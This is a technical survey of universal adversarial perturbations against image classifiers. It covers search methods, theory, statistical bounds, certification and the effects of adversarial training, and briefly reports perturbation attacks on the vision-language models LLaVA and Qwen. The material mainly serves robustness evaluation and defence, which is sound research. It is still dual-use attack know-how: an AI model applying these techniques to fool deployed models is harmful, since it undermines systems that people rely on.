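When mini-batches are small, successive PGD steps can cancel each other. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* with two successive gradients, (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01). Their signs are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), which add up to (0, 2, 2, 0), so the two coordinates with the largest gradients, 1.00 and 0.70, end up where they started. Adding the gradients before taking the sign gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which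 moves all four coordinates in the right direction. Liu and colleagues run a series of trial steps on small batches and add up the gradients before making one real step. Very large batches also avoid the cancellation, but in Liu and colleagues' tests the resulting perturbations worked less well on new images.

### Capping the loss

With an unlimited loss, a search can end up like the earlier example, in which one image with a cross-entropy of 200 outweighed 60 mild errors. Mummadi and colleagues explain that different images usually need different perturbations but must all share one limited δ, so the search can reach the highest loss by producing very confident errors on a few images while the network still classifies the rest correctly.

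The gradient helps explain this. If p is the probability the network gives the correct label, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that label's score is −(1 − p). This is close to zero for images the network still gets confidently right and close to −1 for images it already gets badly wrong. Images on which the attack has already succeeded therefore continue to influence the search.

The remedy is to cap the loss. Mummadi and colleagues use

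L_adv = min(L, −log 0.2)

which is about 1.61. Once p falls below 0.2, the capped loss is constant and the image stops affecting the next step. With five classes or fewer, some other label must then have a higher probability than the correct one. With more classes this is not certain, but it is likely. In the earlier example, the cap puts the two perturbations in the right order: the average loss is about 0.03 for the one that causes a single extreme error and 1.01 for the one that causes 60 mild errors.

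Shafahi and colleagues capped each image's cross-entropy loss at 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the correct label. An image can therefore keep influencing the search long after the network has misclassified it, but only until its loss reaches the cap. Even this loose cap made the attack on the ImageNet network Inception-V3 more successful than no cap. Targeted attacks need a cap less because they lower the cross-entropy of the attacker's chosen label, which can't fall below zero, so the gain from any one image is limited.

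### Stronger searches

The usual benchmark for these searches is the average fooling rate on five ImageNet networks with an ℓ_∞ budget of 10/255. The original DeepFool-based search scores 82.46%, and Liu and colleagues report 95.93% for theirs. The share of images that keep their label falls from about 18% to 4%, so a robustness claim based only on the original search deserves little trust.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the search harder in order to get a stronger result. For each mini-batch, the method first adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, then adjusts the images to lower it further, and only then updates δ to raise it. The permitted adjustments grow as the search goes on. The final test uses the original network and unadjusted images, so the result is still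 a valid lower bound. With 10,000 images the method averages 95.92%, no better than Liu and colleagues' figure. It has an advantage when data are scarce, beating the previous best method by 12 percentage points on average with 500 images. Each update of δ requires twenty extra adjustment steps.

An attacker may not need real images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) adds random noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions, enlarges them, and uses them in place of photographs. This works because the network classifies different parts of a perturbation differently. It labelled one whole perturbation "safe", but labelled regions of it "brain coral" and "puck". The method then searches for a δ that produces abnormally strong activity in the network's layers. The method's average fooling rate on the same five networks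 is 89.95%.

Two other searches are harder to compare with these. Nishad and colleagues attack tabular data such as loan applications, where the values in a changed input must still be consistent with each other. Their method raises the success rate by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points over the strongest alternative, but each perturbation, like each camera sticker, covers only a single class. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations and recombines the most successful. In 64 generations it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9%, and of ViT-B/16, a newer type of image network, from 81.1% to 58.2%. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement only over earlier evolutionary methods, and they penalise large perturbations instead of imposing a fixed ℓ_∞ limit. Their method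 is still a useful cross-check on gradient searches, which can fail merely because a model's gradients are uninformative, since it needs no gradients.

### The smallest budget that reaches an error rate

Instead of fixing the budget and reporting the error, Mummadi and colleagues fix the error rate and report the budget. They define universal robustness as

ε_uni(δ) = the smallest ε for which R_uni(θ, S(ε)) reaches δ

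under the 0–1 loss, where S(ε) contains every perturbation with an ℓ_∞ norm of at most ε. In this expression δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, R_uni is 26.1% at a budget of 1.0, so ε_uni(26.1%) = 1.0.

They estimate ε_uni by binary search. Each trial runs a complete PGD search with a budget at the midpoint of the current range, which is initially 0 to 255. If PGD finds a perturbation with the target error rate, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it continues in the upper half. Ten trials narrow the range to about 0.25. The result is the smallest perturbation found with the target error rate.

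Within each trial, the step sizes follow a shrinking schedule:

α_k = βεγ^k / (1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1))

The step sizes add up to βε over K steps. On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues used K = 200, γ = 0.975 and β = 4. The first step is about a tenth of the budget ε, and the last is less than a thousandth. A coordinate can travel up to four times the budget in total, enough to cross the permitted range twice.

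The estimate is an upper bound on ε_uni, because a better search might succeed with a smaller budget. An unlucky early failure can make it much too high, since one failure at 127.5 restricts all later trials to larger budgets. The published estimates for three models that differed only in training budget (18, 22 and 26) are 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. Real differences between the models may explain part of this variation, but an evaluator who sees such a jump should repeat the search from other random starts and keep the lowest value.

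Most of Mummadi and colleagues' results use a 75% error rate. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 93.25% accuracy, they found ε_uni(75%) to be at most 14.9, so some perturbation within a budget of 14.9 raises the error rate to at least 75%. The error rate at a budget of 5 could still be 8% or 70%, and that difference would matter greatly to a user. Two models with the same ε_uni(75%) can behave quite differently at small budgets, so a fair comparison needs several thresholds or the whole curve of error against budget.

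The threshold must also suit the number of classes. A perturbation that makes the classifier give every input the same label causes 50% errors with two equally common classes and 90% with ten. For the sign classifier in the normal-distribution example, no shift, however large, causes 75% errors, so its ε_uni(75%) is infinite even though a modest shift seriously reduces its accuracy.

### Why one direction works on many inputs

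The best direction for a small per-example attack is straight towards the nearest decision boundary, along the boundary's normal. If the normals for different images had nothing in common, a universal perturbation would do little better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an ℓ_2 norm of about 20,000 to fool a typical ImageNet network on most images, while their universal perturbations have a norm of 2,000.

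They found that the normals have a lot in common. At a norm of 2,000, a random vector fooled the network CaffeNet on 10% of images, a random vector from the 100 directions that best summarised the normals fooled it on 38%, and the perturbation from their search fooled it on 85%. Shared normals therefore explain part of the effect, but searching for a perturbation works much better than choosing randomly among those directions.

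*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose that every image lies at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary and that the normals all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector v with norm at most √(em)/τ, where e ≈ 2.718, such that for at least a share 1 − τ of the images, adding v or −v changes the label. The proof shows that a v drawn at random from the subspace succeeds on each image with probability at least 1 − τ. The expected share of images on which it succeeds is therefore at least 1 − τ, so some particular v must do at least that well.

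This theorem has two shortcomings as an explanation. First, a universal attacker has to choose between v and −v, and for a two-class linear classifier with balanced classes, either choice changes only half of the labels. Second, capturing the normals of deep networks takes so many dimensions that the bound on the norm becomes large.

The second theorem uses the curvature of the boundary instead. Someone who stands one metre from a long straight wall and walks parallel to it never reaches it. In a round room with a radius of five metres, the same person would hit the wall after three metres. Similarly, if the boundary curves around an image, a sideways move can reach it. One sideways direction can work for many images, even if their nearest boundary points lie in different directions.

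For this theorem, the boundary near almost every image must fit a quadratic approximation. There must also be a subspace with m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary curves around the image with a curvature of at least κ along a share 1 − β of the directions. Then some single vector v changes the label of at least a share 1 − τ − β of the images, and its norm is at most

√(2 log(2/τ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

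The first term covers the case where v points partly away from an image's nearest boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random direction in a larger subspace is more likely to be nearly perpendicular to any given normal. The second term is roughly the sideways distance to the boundary, which shrinks as the curvature grows.

The researchers tested this idea on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, using 100 images to find the directions with the highest average curvature. Random vectors from that subspace, with a fifth of the norm that random noise would need, fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images. The DeepFool-based search did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. These results are good evidence that shared curvature matters in a small network. The evidence for larger networks is weaker and consists mainly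 of plots showing that the boundary curves strongly along universal perturbations and hardly at all along random directions.

### How universal and per-example perturbations differ

Park and colleagues compared universal and per-example perturbations on a ten-class version of ImageNet, with classes such as "bird" and "truck". They made all the perturbations with PGD and aimed each at a chosen label, so their results may not hold for other searches.

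When enlarged for viewing, a universal perturbation towards "bird" contains shapes that look like birds, while a per-example perturbation looks like noise. Park and colleagues tested 64 random patches of a universal perturbation one at a time and found that the patches that most resembled the target were the most successful. Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the success rate of per-example perturbations drops to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

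In another experiment, Park and colleagues gave each training image a random label, added a perturbation towards that label, and trained a new network on the results. Because the labels were random, the network could learn about the classes only from the perturbations. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 74.5% after training with per-example perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing. So although universal perturbations look more meaningful to people, they contain less of the information that networks use to classify images. They also transfer less well to other networks.

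The change begins with quite small groups of images. The new network's accuracy was 57.4% when each perturbation came from a search over eight images, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256. Recognisable shapes became obvious only with about 64 images or more.

Mummadi and colleagues offer an explanation based on street scenes. A per-example attacker knows where things are in the picture, so the attack can weaken what is already there, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal attacker doesn't know what the picture will contain, so it can only add patterns strong enough to override whatever is there. When they added an untargeted universal perturbation to their ImageNet test images, the undefended network gave nearly all of the images the same wrong label, which also fits this explanation.

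## Going from a sample to the whole distribution

Every search in the previous section works on a finite set of images, but R_uni is an average over the whole distribution D. Given n independent draws (x_i, y_i) from D, a search tries to raise the sample average

g_n(δ) = (1/n) Σ L(θ, x_i + δ, y_i)

For a δ fixed in advance, the expected value of g_n(δ) is the population average g(δ). If the attacker picks δ because g_n(δ) is high, the sample average tends to overstate g(δ).

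### Why a universal perturbation can overfit

An attacker adds a universal perturbation to images they have never seen, so the perturbation has to generalise over D, as Mummadi and colleagues point out. Like a model's weights, it can overfit to chance patterns in the sample that don't recur in new data.

A perturbation for a 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 adjustable numbers. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), which studies networks that label every pixel of a picture, gives this high dimension as a reason to expect overfitting. The paper therefore optimises one small tile and repeats it across the picture, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust.

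*Semantic Router* (2025) contains a clear case of overfitting in attacks on LLaVA and Qwen, two models that answer questions about images. With 10 search images, the perturbations succeeded almost every time on those images. In one LLaVA experiment, however, they succeeded on only 2 of 20 test images (10%), compared with 19 of 20 (95%) with 50 search images. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 32% and 75% to nearly 100%, so each rate is imprecise, but chance can't explain the difference.

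A per-example perturbation only has to work on one input, which the attacker already has. For a fixed model, an evaluator can estimate R_adv by attacking every image in a fresh sample and averaging the resulting losses. If the attacks are exact, this estimate is unbiased, because each worst-case loss M(x, y) depends on a single example.

The per-example risk of a trained model can still differ greatly between training and test data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and 47% on test images. The weights have overfitted, rather than the perturbations, since the attacker makes a new perturbation for every test image.

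### Two opposite biases

Suppose an evaluator could find the exact maximum of g_n over S. For any fixed δ₀ in S, this maximum is at least g_n(δ₀), so its expected value is at least g(δ₀). Since that holds for every δ₀, the expected maximum is at least R_uni, so any bias in this estimate of R_uni is upward.

Now suppose the evaluator takes the perturbation δ̂ that a search has found and scores it on fresh images. The search never used these images, so the expected score is g(δ̂), which can't exceed R_uni. The score on fresh data therefore underestimates R_uni on average, or matches it if δ̂ is a worst perturbation for D. Together the two results bracket R_uni:

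E[ score of δ̂ on fresh data ] ≤ R_uni ≤ E[ max over δ in S of g_n(δ) ]

The earlier example with two normal distributions shows how fast the upper side approaches R_uni. Here the attacker can choose only between shifts of +0.5 and −0.5, which are equally harmful and give R_uni = 18.8%. The attacker tries both on a sample and keeps the one that causes more errors.

| Sample size n | Expected error rate of the better shift on the sample |
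|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 100 | 20.7% |
| 1,000 | 19.4% |

With one example, the universal attacker can choose the best shift for that example, just as a per-example attacker does, so the expected maximum is R_adv. It never rises as n grows. The expected maximum for a sample of n equals the heap risk with sharedness n, which some training methods use. On fresh data, the chosen shift scores 18.8% on average at every sample size because both shifts are equally good. If one were better, an attacker with a small sample would sometimes pick the worse one, and the average score on fresh data would be below R_uni.

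The upper bound requires the exact maximum, because an inexact search may stop at a value below R_uni even on the sample it searched. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, plain gradient ascent fell about 29 percentage points short of PGD, so its result would have been far too low as an upper bound.

Searching for a perturbation on the network's own training images can also invalidate the upper bound, because the network does unusually well on them. In Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, InceptionV1 had a clean accuracy of 76.9% on training images and 69.7% on validation images. Under the DeepFool-based perturbation, its error rate was 56.5% on training images and 59.3% on validation images. VGG16 showed the same pattern, with error rates of 60.5% and 64.0%. Overfitting by the perturbation would make the error rate higher on training images, but overfitting by the network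 can hide this effect.

### Bounds for one perturbation and for all of them

Lei and colleagues give a finite-sample bound for a universal perturbation. If the loss always lies between 0 and C, then for any fixed δ, with probability at least 1 − η,

|g_n(δ) − g(δ)| ≤ C √( log(4/η) / (2n) )

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. Lei and colleagues average their loss over random noise added to the input, but the proof depends only on the range of the loss. The 4 in the bound would be a 2 if their theorem didn't split η between this bound and another one. For an error rate on 1,000 images, the bound gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence.

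The bound requires δ to be fixed before the sample is drawn. For each such δ, it fails on at most 5% of samples, but it can fail on different samples for different perturbations. Searching for a δ with an unusually high score on the sample therefore tends to find one for which the bound fails.

For example, suppose that 10,000 perturbations each cause errors on 10% of D. On a sample of 10 images, each perturbation has a 0.16% chance of causing at least five errors. On average, about 16 of the 10,000 will do so, and if a search returns one of these, its error rate on the sample will be at least 50%.

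A union bound gives a margin that holds for all K candidate perturbations at once. It adds up the K probabilities that the margin fails, which replaces log(2/η) with log(2K/η) in the formula for the margin. For 10,000 candidates and 1,000 images, the margin at 95% confidence grows from 4.3 to 8.0 percentage points.

S usually contains infinitely many perturbations, so the argument needs a further step:

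1. Choose a finite set of centres such that every δ in S is within a distance u of one of them. For a ball of radius ε in d dimensions, (3ε/u)^d centres are enough. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) uses the same count for a ball of network weights.
2. Apply the union bound to the centres.
3. Assume that the loss changes by at most Λ times the distance when δ moves. Replacing δ with its nearest centre then changes both g_n and g by at most Λu.

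The result holds for all δ in S at once, including one that the attacker chose on the same sample. With probability at least 1 − η,

|g_n(δ) − g(δ)| ≤ 2Λu + C √( (d log(3ε/u) + log(2/η)) / (2n) )

The 0–1 loss jumps, so step 3 rules it out, but a capped and continuous loss can satisfy the assumption.

This bound is very weak for images because their input dimension d is large. With C = 1 and u = ε/10, reducing the second term to 0.05 takes about 2 million images for CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, and about 100 million for 224-by-224 colour images. Optimising a repeated tile would tighten the bound, since d would then be the number of values in the tile.

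Measured gaps are far smaller. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared fooling rates on their 10,000 search images with rates on 50,000 validation images, for six networks and two norms. The validation rate was never more than 2.4 percentage points lower, and in three of the twelve comparisons it was slightly higher. The search images came from ImageNet's training set, so some overfitting may be hidden, but nothing suggests that an attacker needs millions of images. The covering bound shows that overfitting disappears with enough data, but it can't be used to estimate how much data is needed.

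A bound that depends on the actual network could be tighter. The general theorem that Yin and colleagues use bounds the gap for a whole class of models using the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its functions can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. The theorem also covers perturbations if the class contains one function, L(θ, x + δ, y), for each δ in S. But computing this complexity for a deep network requires another hard maximisation over S.

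### An upper limit that needs only the worst perturbation

A defender who wants an upper limit on R_uni doesn't need a bound that holds for every δ. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, prove such a limit with no dependence on the dimension. Their method can prove, for some images and perturbations, that the network still gives the right label. (A later section explains how.) Let V_n(δ) be the share of the sample for which it can prove this under δ. Their Theorem 2 implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, the network's accuracy on D under every δ in S is at least

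min over δ in S of V_n(δ) − t*

where the margin t* solves

(1 + 4t*) ln(1 + 4t*) − 4t* = (4/n) ln(1/η)

Under the 0–1 loss, R_uni is therefore at most 1 − min V_n(δ) + t*.

The proof starts from δ*, the perturbation that gives the lowest accuracy on D. This perturbation is unknown, but it depends only on the network and D, so it is fixed before the sample is drawn. A concentration inequality for a single fixed perturbation shows that V_n(δ*) is unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than t*. That expected value is at most the true accuracy under δ*, because the method proves an answer correct only when it is correct. The minimum of V_n over S is at most V_n(δ*), so the true accuracy under δ* is at least min V_n(δ) − t* unless that unlikely excess occurs. The proof needs no union bound over S because it applies the concentration inequality only at δ*.

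*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) uses the same technique for a choice among models, in a step that applies Hoeffding's inequality only to the best model in the class. If no model is exactly the best, a nearly best one is enough, and a nearly worst perturbation can likewise replace δ*.

The argument gives an upper limit on R_uni, but it can't show that a perturbation with a high score on the sample will also have a high score on D. It also needs the exact minimum of V_n over S, or a proven lower limit on it. Zeng and colleagues get the exact minimum from an optimisation solver. Using a gradient search instead would lose the guarantee, because the search might miss the worst perturbation for the sample.

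The margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points, are:

| Sample size n | t* | Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.7 | 38.7 |
| 100 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Zeng and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which gives small margins when the variance is small, but they lose that advantage by replacing the variance with its largest possible value, 1/4. The simpler Hoeffding margin, √(ln(1/η)/(2n)), is valid in the same proof and is smaller at every sample size. An exact binomial confidence limit is also valid and usually gives an even smaller margin.

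In one example, Zeng and colleagues apply the theorem to a small MNIST network, using 1,000 images and an ℓ_∞ budget of 6/255. They conclude with 90% confidence that the network's accuracy under any universal perturbation in S exceeds 84.73%. The margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the certified share of the sample must have been about 88.2%. An exact binomial limit based on that share would be about 86.8%.

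For the same network and budget, the certified share averaged only 78.7% on samples of 100 images. The worst perturbation for a small sample can be tailored to quirks of those particular images, so the first of the two biases would make the certified share rise like this as the sample grows. Most of Zeng and colleagues' tables use samples of 100 and report the certified share without subtracting a margin. Applying those figures to D with 95% confidence requires subtracting about 13 percentage points.

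### How many images an attacker needs

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues varied the number of images they used to find a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. With 500 images, the perturbation fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images. They considered this remarkable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so they had used fewer than one image per class. With 10,000 images, the fooling rate was 78.9%.

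Newer searches achieve much higher fooling rates with 500 images. Zhang and colleagues ran several on the same networks with an ℓ_∞ budget of 10/255. The table shows fooling rates on validation images, including those for Liu and colleagues' gradient aggregation method and Zhang and colleagues' own dynamic maximin method.

| Search | GoogLeNet, 500 images | GoogLeNet, 10,000 images | ResNet-152, 500 images | ResNet-152, 10,000 images |
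|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool-based | 15.9% | 55.0% | 18.0% | 57.4% |
| Stochastic PGD | 55.4% | 86.1% | 18.9% | 90.3% |
| Gradient aggregation | 68.1% | 88.5% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Dynamic maximin | 88.1% | 93.3% | 83.9% | 92.9% |

Limiting an attacker to 500 images gives little protection against a good search. On ResNet-152, stochastic PGD with 500 images would make the network look safe, but the newest search with the same number fools it on most images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) reports that changing the number of search images made little difference to two kinds of attack on ResNet-50, even with only 100 images. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that the fooling rate levels off once the sample is large enough.

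In these comparisons, a low score on new images can come from too short a search as well as from overfitting. With Zhang and colleagues' 20 passes and batches of 125, stochastic PGD makes 80 updates on 500 images and 1,600 on 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a test on Inception-V3 by making more passes over smaller samples: 100 over 500 images, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and 10 over larger samples. The attack still became much stronger once there were more images than classes, which suggests that the number of images itself matters.

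### Splitting the data

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by taking images that were not in the network's training set and dividing them at random into three parts.

1. Search. Run several kinds of search from several random starts, and keep every resulting perturbation as a candidate. Add the zero perturbation, so that the result is unlikely to fall far below the ordinary error rate.
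2. Selection. Score all the candidates on the second part and keep the one with the highest error rate. Use this part for every other choice too, such as the step size and the number of passes.
3. Test. Score the chosen perturbation once on the third part. To get a lower limit on R_uni, subtract √(ln(1/η)/(2m)), where m is the number of test images.

The second part also helps diagnose a weak result. If a perturbation scores much higher on the search images than on the selection images, it has overfitted, and more search images should help. If both scores are low, the search may be too weak, so a longer run or a different method is worth trying. If both stay low under several strong methods, the model may be robust.

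The winner's selection score can't safely replace its test score, because the evaluator chose the winner for scoring high on the selection images. With 20 candidates and 1,000 selection images, the expected selection score can exceed the winner's true error rate by up to 3.9 percentage points.

The required accuracy determines the size of the test part. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 600 images, 2 points about 3,750 and 1 point about 15,000. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which an evaluator could divide into 5,000 for search, 1,000 for selection and 4,000 for testing. If the chosen perturbation causes an error rate of 86% on the test part, R_uni is at least 84% with 95% confidence.

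When images are scarce, the evaluator can merge the selection and test parts and correct the margin for the number of candidates K, which makes it √(ln(K/η)/(2m)). For 20 candidates and 5,000 images, the margin is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the separate test part of 4,000 images.

Mummadi and colleagues searched for perturbations on 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and scored the results on 512 test images. For a single perturbation, 512 images give a margin of 5.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Their binary search for the smallest budget involves up to ten trials. If every trial uses the same 512 images, those images serve for both selection and testing, and the margin grows to 7.2 points for ten candidates. Their street-scene experiments used only 16 test images. Each contains about half a million pixels, but pixels within an image are not independent, so the effective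 sample is much smaller than the pixel count.

A test part is good for one evaluation. If developers retrain the model because of a poor test score, the new model depends on those images, so the next evaluation needs fresh ones. The evaluator also has to repeat the search for the worst perturbation, since it may be different for the new model.

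## What adversarial training guarantees about universal risk

Developers whose model scores badly on such a test usually retrain it, most often with adversarial training. Standard adversarial training uses PGD to make a new perturbation for every training example, so it lowers R_adv. Since R_uni can never exceed R_adv, this also lowers an upper bound on R_uni. But that bound may be too high to be useful, and the estimate of R_adv computed during training may not be an upper bound on R_uni.

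### The objective and the role of σ

Mummadi and colleagues write the objective of adversarial training as

σ · R_adv(θ, S) + (1 − σ) · R_exp(θ)

where σ is a weight between 0 and 1. A higher σ puts more emphasis on perturbed examples, and a lower σ puts more on accuracy without an attack.

At σ = 1, the training objective is R_adv, an upper bound on R_uni. At σ = 0, the method is ordinary training and the objective is R_exp, a lower bound on R_uni. Minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that R_uni is small. In the toy case with inputs at −1 and +1 and a budget of 1.5, for example, the sign classifier has an R_exp of 0 but an R_uni of 1/2.

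For σ between 0 and 1, the objective is a mixture of R_exp and R_adv that can be above or below R_uni. In the example with two normal distributions and a budget of 0.5, R_exp is 15.9%, R_uni is 18.8% and R_adv is 30.9%. The mixture is 17.4% at σ = 0.1, below R_uni, and 23.4% at σ = 0.5, above it. It equals R_uni at a σ of about 0.19, but this value differs from model to model. No σ below 1 gives an upper bound on R_uni for every model, because the mixture is below R_uni whenever R_uni equals R_adv and R_exp is less than both.

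The mixture does imply a weaker limit. If the loss is never negative, neither is the R_exp term, so for any σ above 0

R_uni ≤ R_adv ≤ (value of the objective) / σ

With σ = 0.3, this limit is 3.3 times the value of the objective. A developer who records the two terms separately can get a tighter limit by using R_adv alone.

The guarantee holds however the model was trained. If a model's true R_adv is 5% for some S and loss, its R_uni for the same S and loss is at most 5%. The limit also covers an attacker who can use only part of S, but not one with a larger budget or a different norm. Training usually uses cross-entropy, and the error rate is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. Guaranteeing a universal error rate of at most 10% from cross-entropy therefore requires an average worst-case cross-entropy of 0.069 or less. Counting errors under attack directly gives a tighter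 limit.

The upper bound on universal risk is often still high. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Yin and colleagues cite, the test results would guarantee only that the universal error rate is at most about 53%, even if the attack had found an adversarial perturbation for every example that has one.

### When the computed figure is not a bound

The argument requires the true R_adv, but PGD finds only a lower bound on it. Mummadi and colleagues therefore add the condition that the attack must come close to the worst perturbation. Otherwise, the computed figure can fall below R_uni. For example, PixelDefend's original evaluation put its per-example error rate at 25%, when the true rate was over 90%. A universal perturbation that caused 40% errors would have exceeded the 25% estimate without contradicting the theory.

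Attacks made during training are especially likely to fall short of the worst case, because they have to use little computation. On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues used four PGD steps per example, or about eight forward and backward passes through the network. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) evaluate finished models with sets of attacks that use up to 12,000 passes per image. They compare each set with the best result for each image from a full pool of attacks. They tested their sets on 13 defended models that were not used to choose them. Their sets came at least as close to the pool's results as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 10 of these models for ℓ_∞ and 12 for ℓ_2.

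For ℓ_∞, AutoAttack scored over 98 on every model, on a scale where 100 means matching the pool. Strong attacks agree closely on these models, which gives some reassurance about published per-example figures but doesn't prove them, because gradient-based searches could all miss the same perturbation. Scionis and colleagues point out that high measured robustness may come from a strong defence or a weak attack.

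An evaluator can make the two measured risks consistent by adding the best universal δ found to every test image and keeping the higher of each image's losses under PGD and under δ. The resulting estimate of R_adv is at least as high as the measured universal risk on those images. It is still a lower bound on R_adv, but if δ causes a higher loss than PGD on many images, the per-example attack is too weak. Only a proven upper limit on each example's worst loss, which a later section covers, can guarantee that R_adv is no higher than a given value.

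Another problem is that adversarial training measures R_adv on the training examples, not on D. Based on the training figures, the network that Yin and colleagues cite would appear to have a universal error rate of at most 4%, instead of at most 53%.

Fresh test data solve this problem because Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to their worst-case losses. With 10,000 test images, R_uni is at most the worst-case error rate on those images plus 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The bound requires the exact worst case for each image, or a proven upper limit on it.

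### A choice the bound gets wrong

Minimising R_adv can select the wrong model, as it did for the two normal distributions at a budget of 1.5, where it selected a constant classifier. This can also happen when both models are accurate without an attack.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the attacker has an ℓ_2 budget of 0.5. Each input contains:

- a feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time
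- ten coordinates, of which nine are zero and one, in a random position, is 0.4 times the label
- an index giving the position of the non-zero coordinate, which the attacker can't alter

Model A outputs the sign of the feature. Reversing that sign takes a change of more than 1, so no attack within the budget can change A's output, and A is wrong on 10% of inputs with or without an attack.

Model B uses the index to find the non-zero coordinate and outputs its sign. Without an attack, it makes no errors. A per-example attacker sees which coordinate matters and moves it by just over 0.4, across zero, so B gets every input wrong.

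The universal attacker must choose in advance which coordinates to shift. Shifting two of them far enough would take a perturbation of length at least 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker can shift only one far enough. B uses that coordinate on a tenth of the inputs, and a fixed shift causes errors for only one of the two labels, so B's universal error rate is 5%.

| Model | R_exp | R_uni | R_adv |
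|---|---|---|---|
| A: the unalterable feature | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B: the indexed coordinate | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| C: one fixed coordinate | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| A and B combined | 0% | 1% | 10% |

At σ = 1, adversarial training selects A over B, although B has half A's universal risk. With the 0–1 loss, the mixed objective is 0.1 for A and σ for B, so minimizing it selects A whenever σ is above 0.1.

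Lowering σ isn't a reliable remedy. Suppose the inputs also have an eleventh coordinate that is always 0.4 times the label, and model C outputs that coordinate's sign. A single shift makes C wrong on every input with one of the labels, so its universal risk is 50%. When σ is below 0.1, B and C both score better than A. But B and C have the same score for every σ, so the objective gives no reason to choose B over C, even though C's universal risk is ten times B's.

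The outcome also depends on which models the trainer can choose from. A combined model could output the sign of the indexed coordinate when its value is more than 0.1 from zero, and the sign of A's feature otherwise. A per-example attacker can move the coordinate into the uncertain range but not past it, so the model falls back on A's feature and has A's error rate of 10%. The universal attacker can do this to at most two coordinates. These cover a fifth of the inputs, half of those have the vulnerable label, and the feature is wrong on 10% of them, so the universal error rate is 1%. The combined model ties with A at σ = 1, and the training objective favours it for any σ between 0 and 1, so some weight on clean accuracy can also help reduce universal risk.

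The measures disagree in the same way on two real networks. Mummadi and colleagues trained one street-scene network with standard adversarial training and another with perturbations shared by several images, and the two had similar accuracy without an attack. Per-example attacks aimed at a chosen output succeeded at a budget of 11 on the standard network and 5.9 on the other. Universal attacks with the same aim succeeded at 62.5 and 111.7, respectively. All four budgets are upper bounds on the smallest budget that would work. A developer who ranked these networks by per-example robustness would choose the one that was easier to attack universally.

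### Measured gains from standard adversarial training

The most detailed evidence is from Mummadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. They started with an ordinarily trained ResNet20, an image network with 20 layers, and fine-tuned it for 65 passes through the training data. They repeated this with nine training budgets and four values of σ, producing 36 networks with standard adversarial training. For each, they searched for the smallest universal perturbation that caused at least 75% errors, ε_uni(75%). This selection shows the trade-off with accuracy:

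| σ | Training budget | Accuracy without an attack | ε_uni(75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | none | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 92.2% | 28.1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 91.5% | 32.9 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 89.1% | 42.1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 83.0% | 50.6 |
| 0.9 | 26 | 68.2% | 59.8 |

The first gain in robustness nearly doubles the perturbation that the attacker needs and lowers accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Raising the required perturbation from 50.6 to 59.8 lowers accuracy by almost 15 points.

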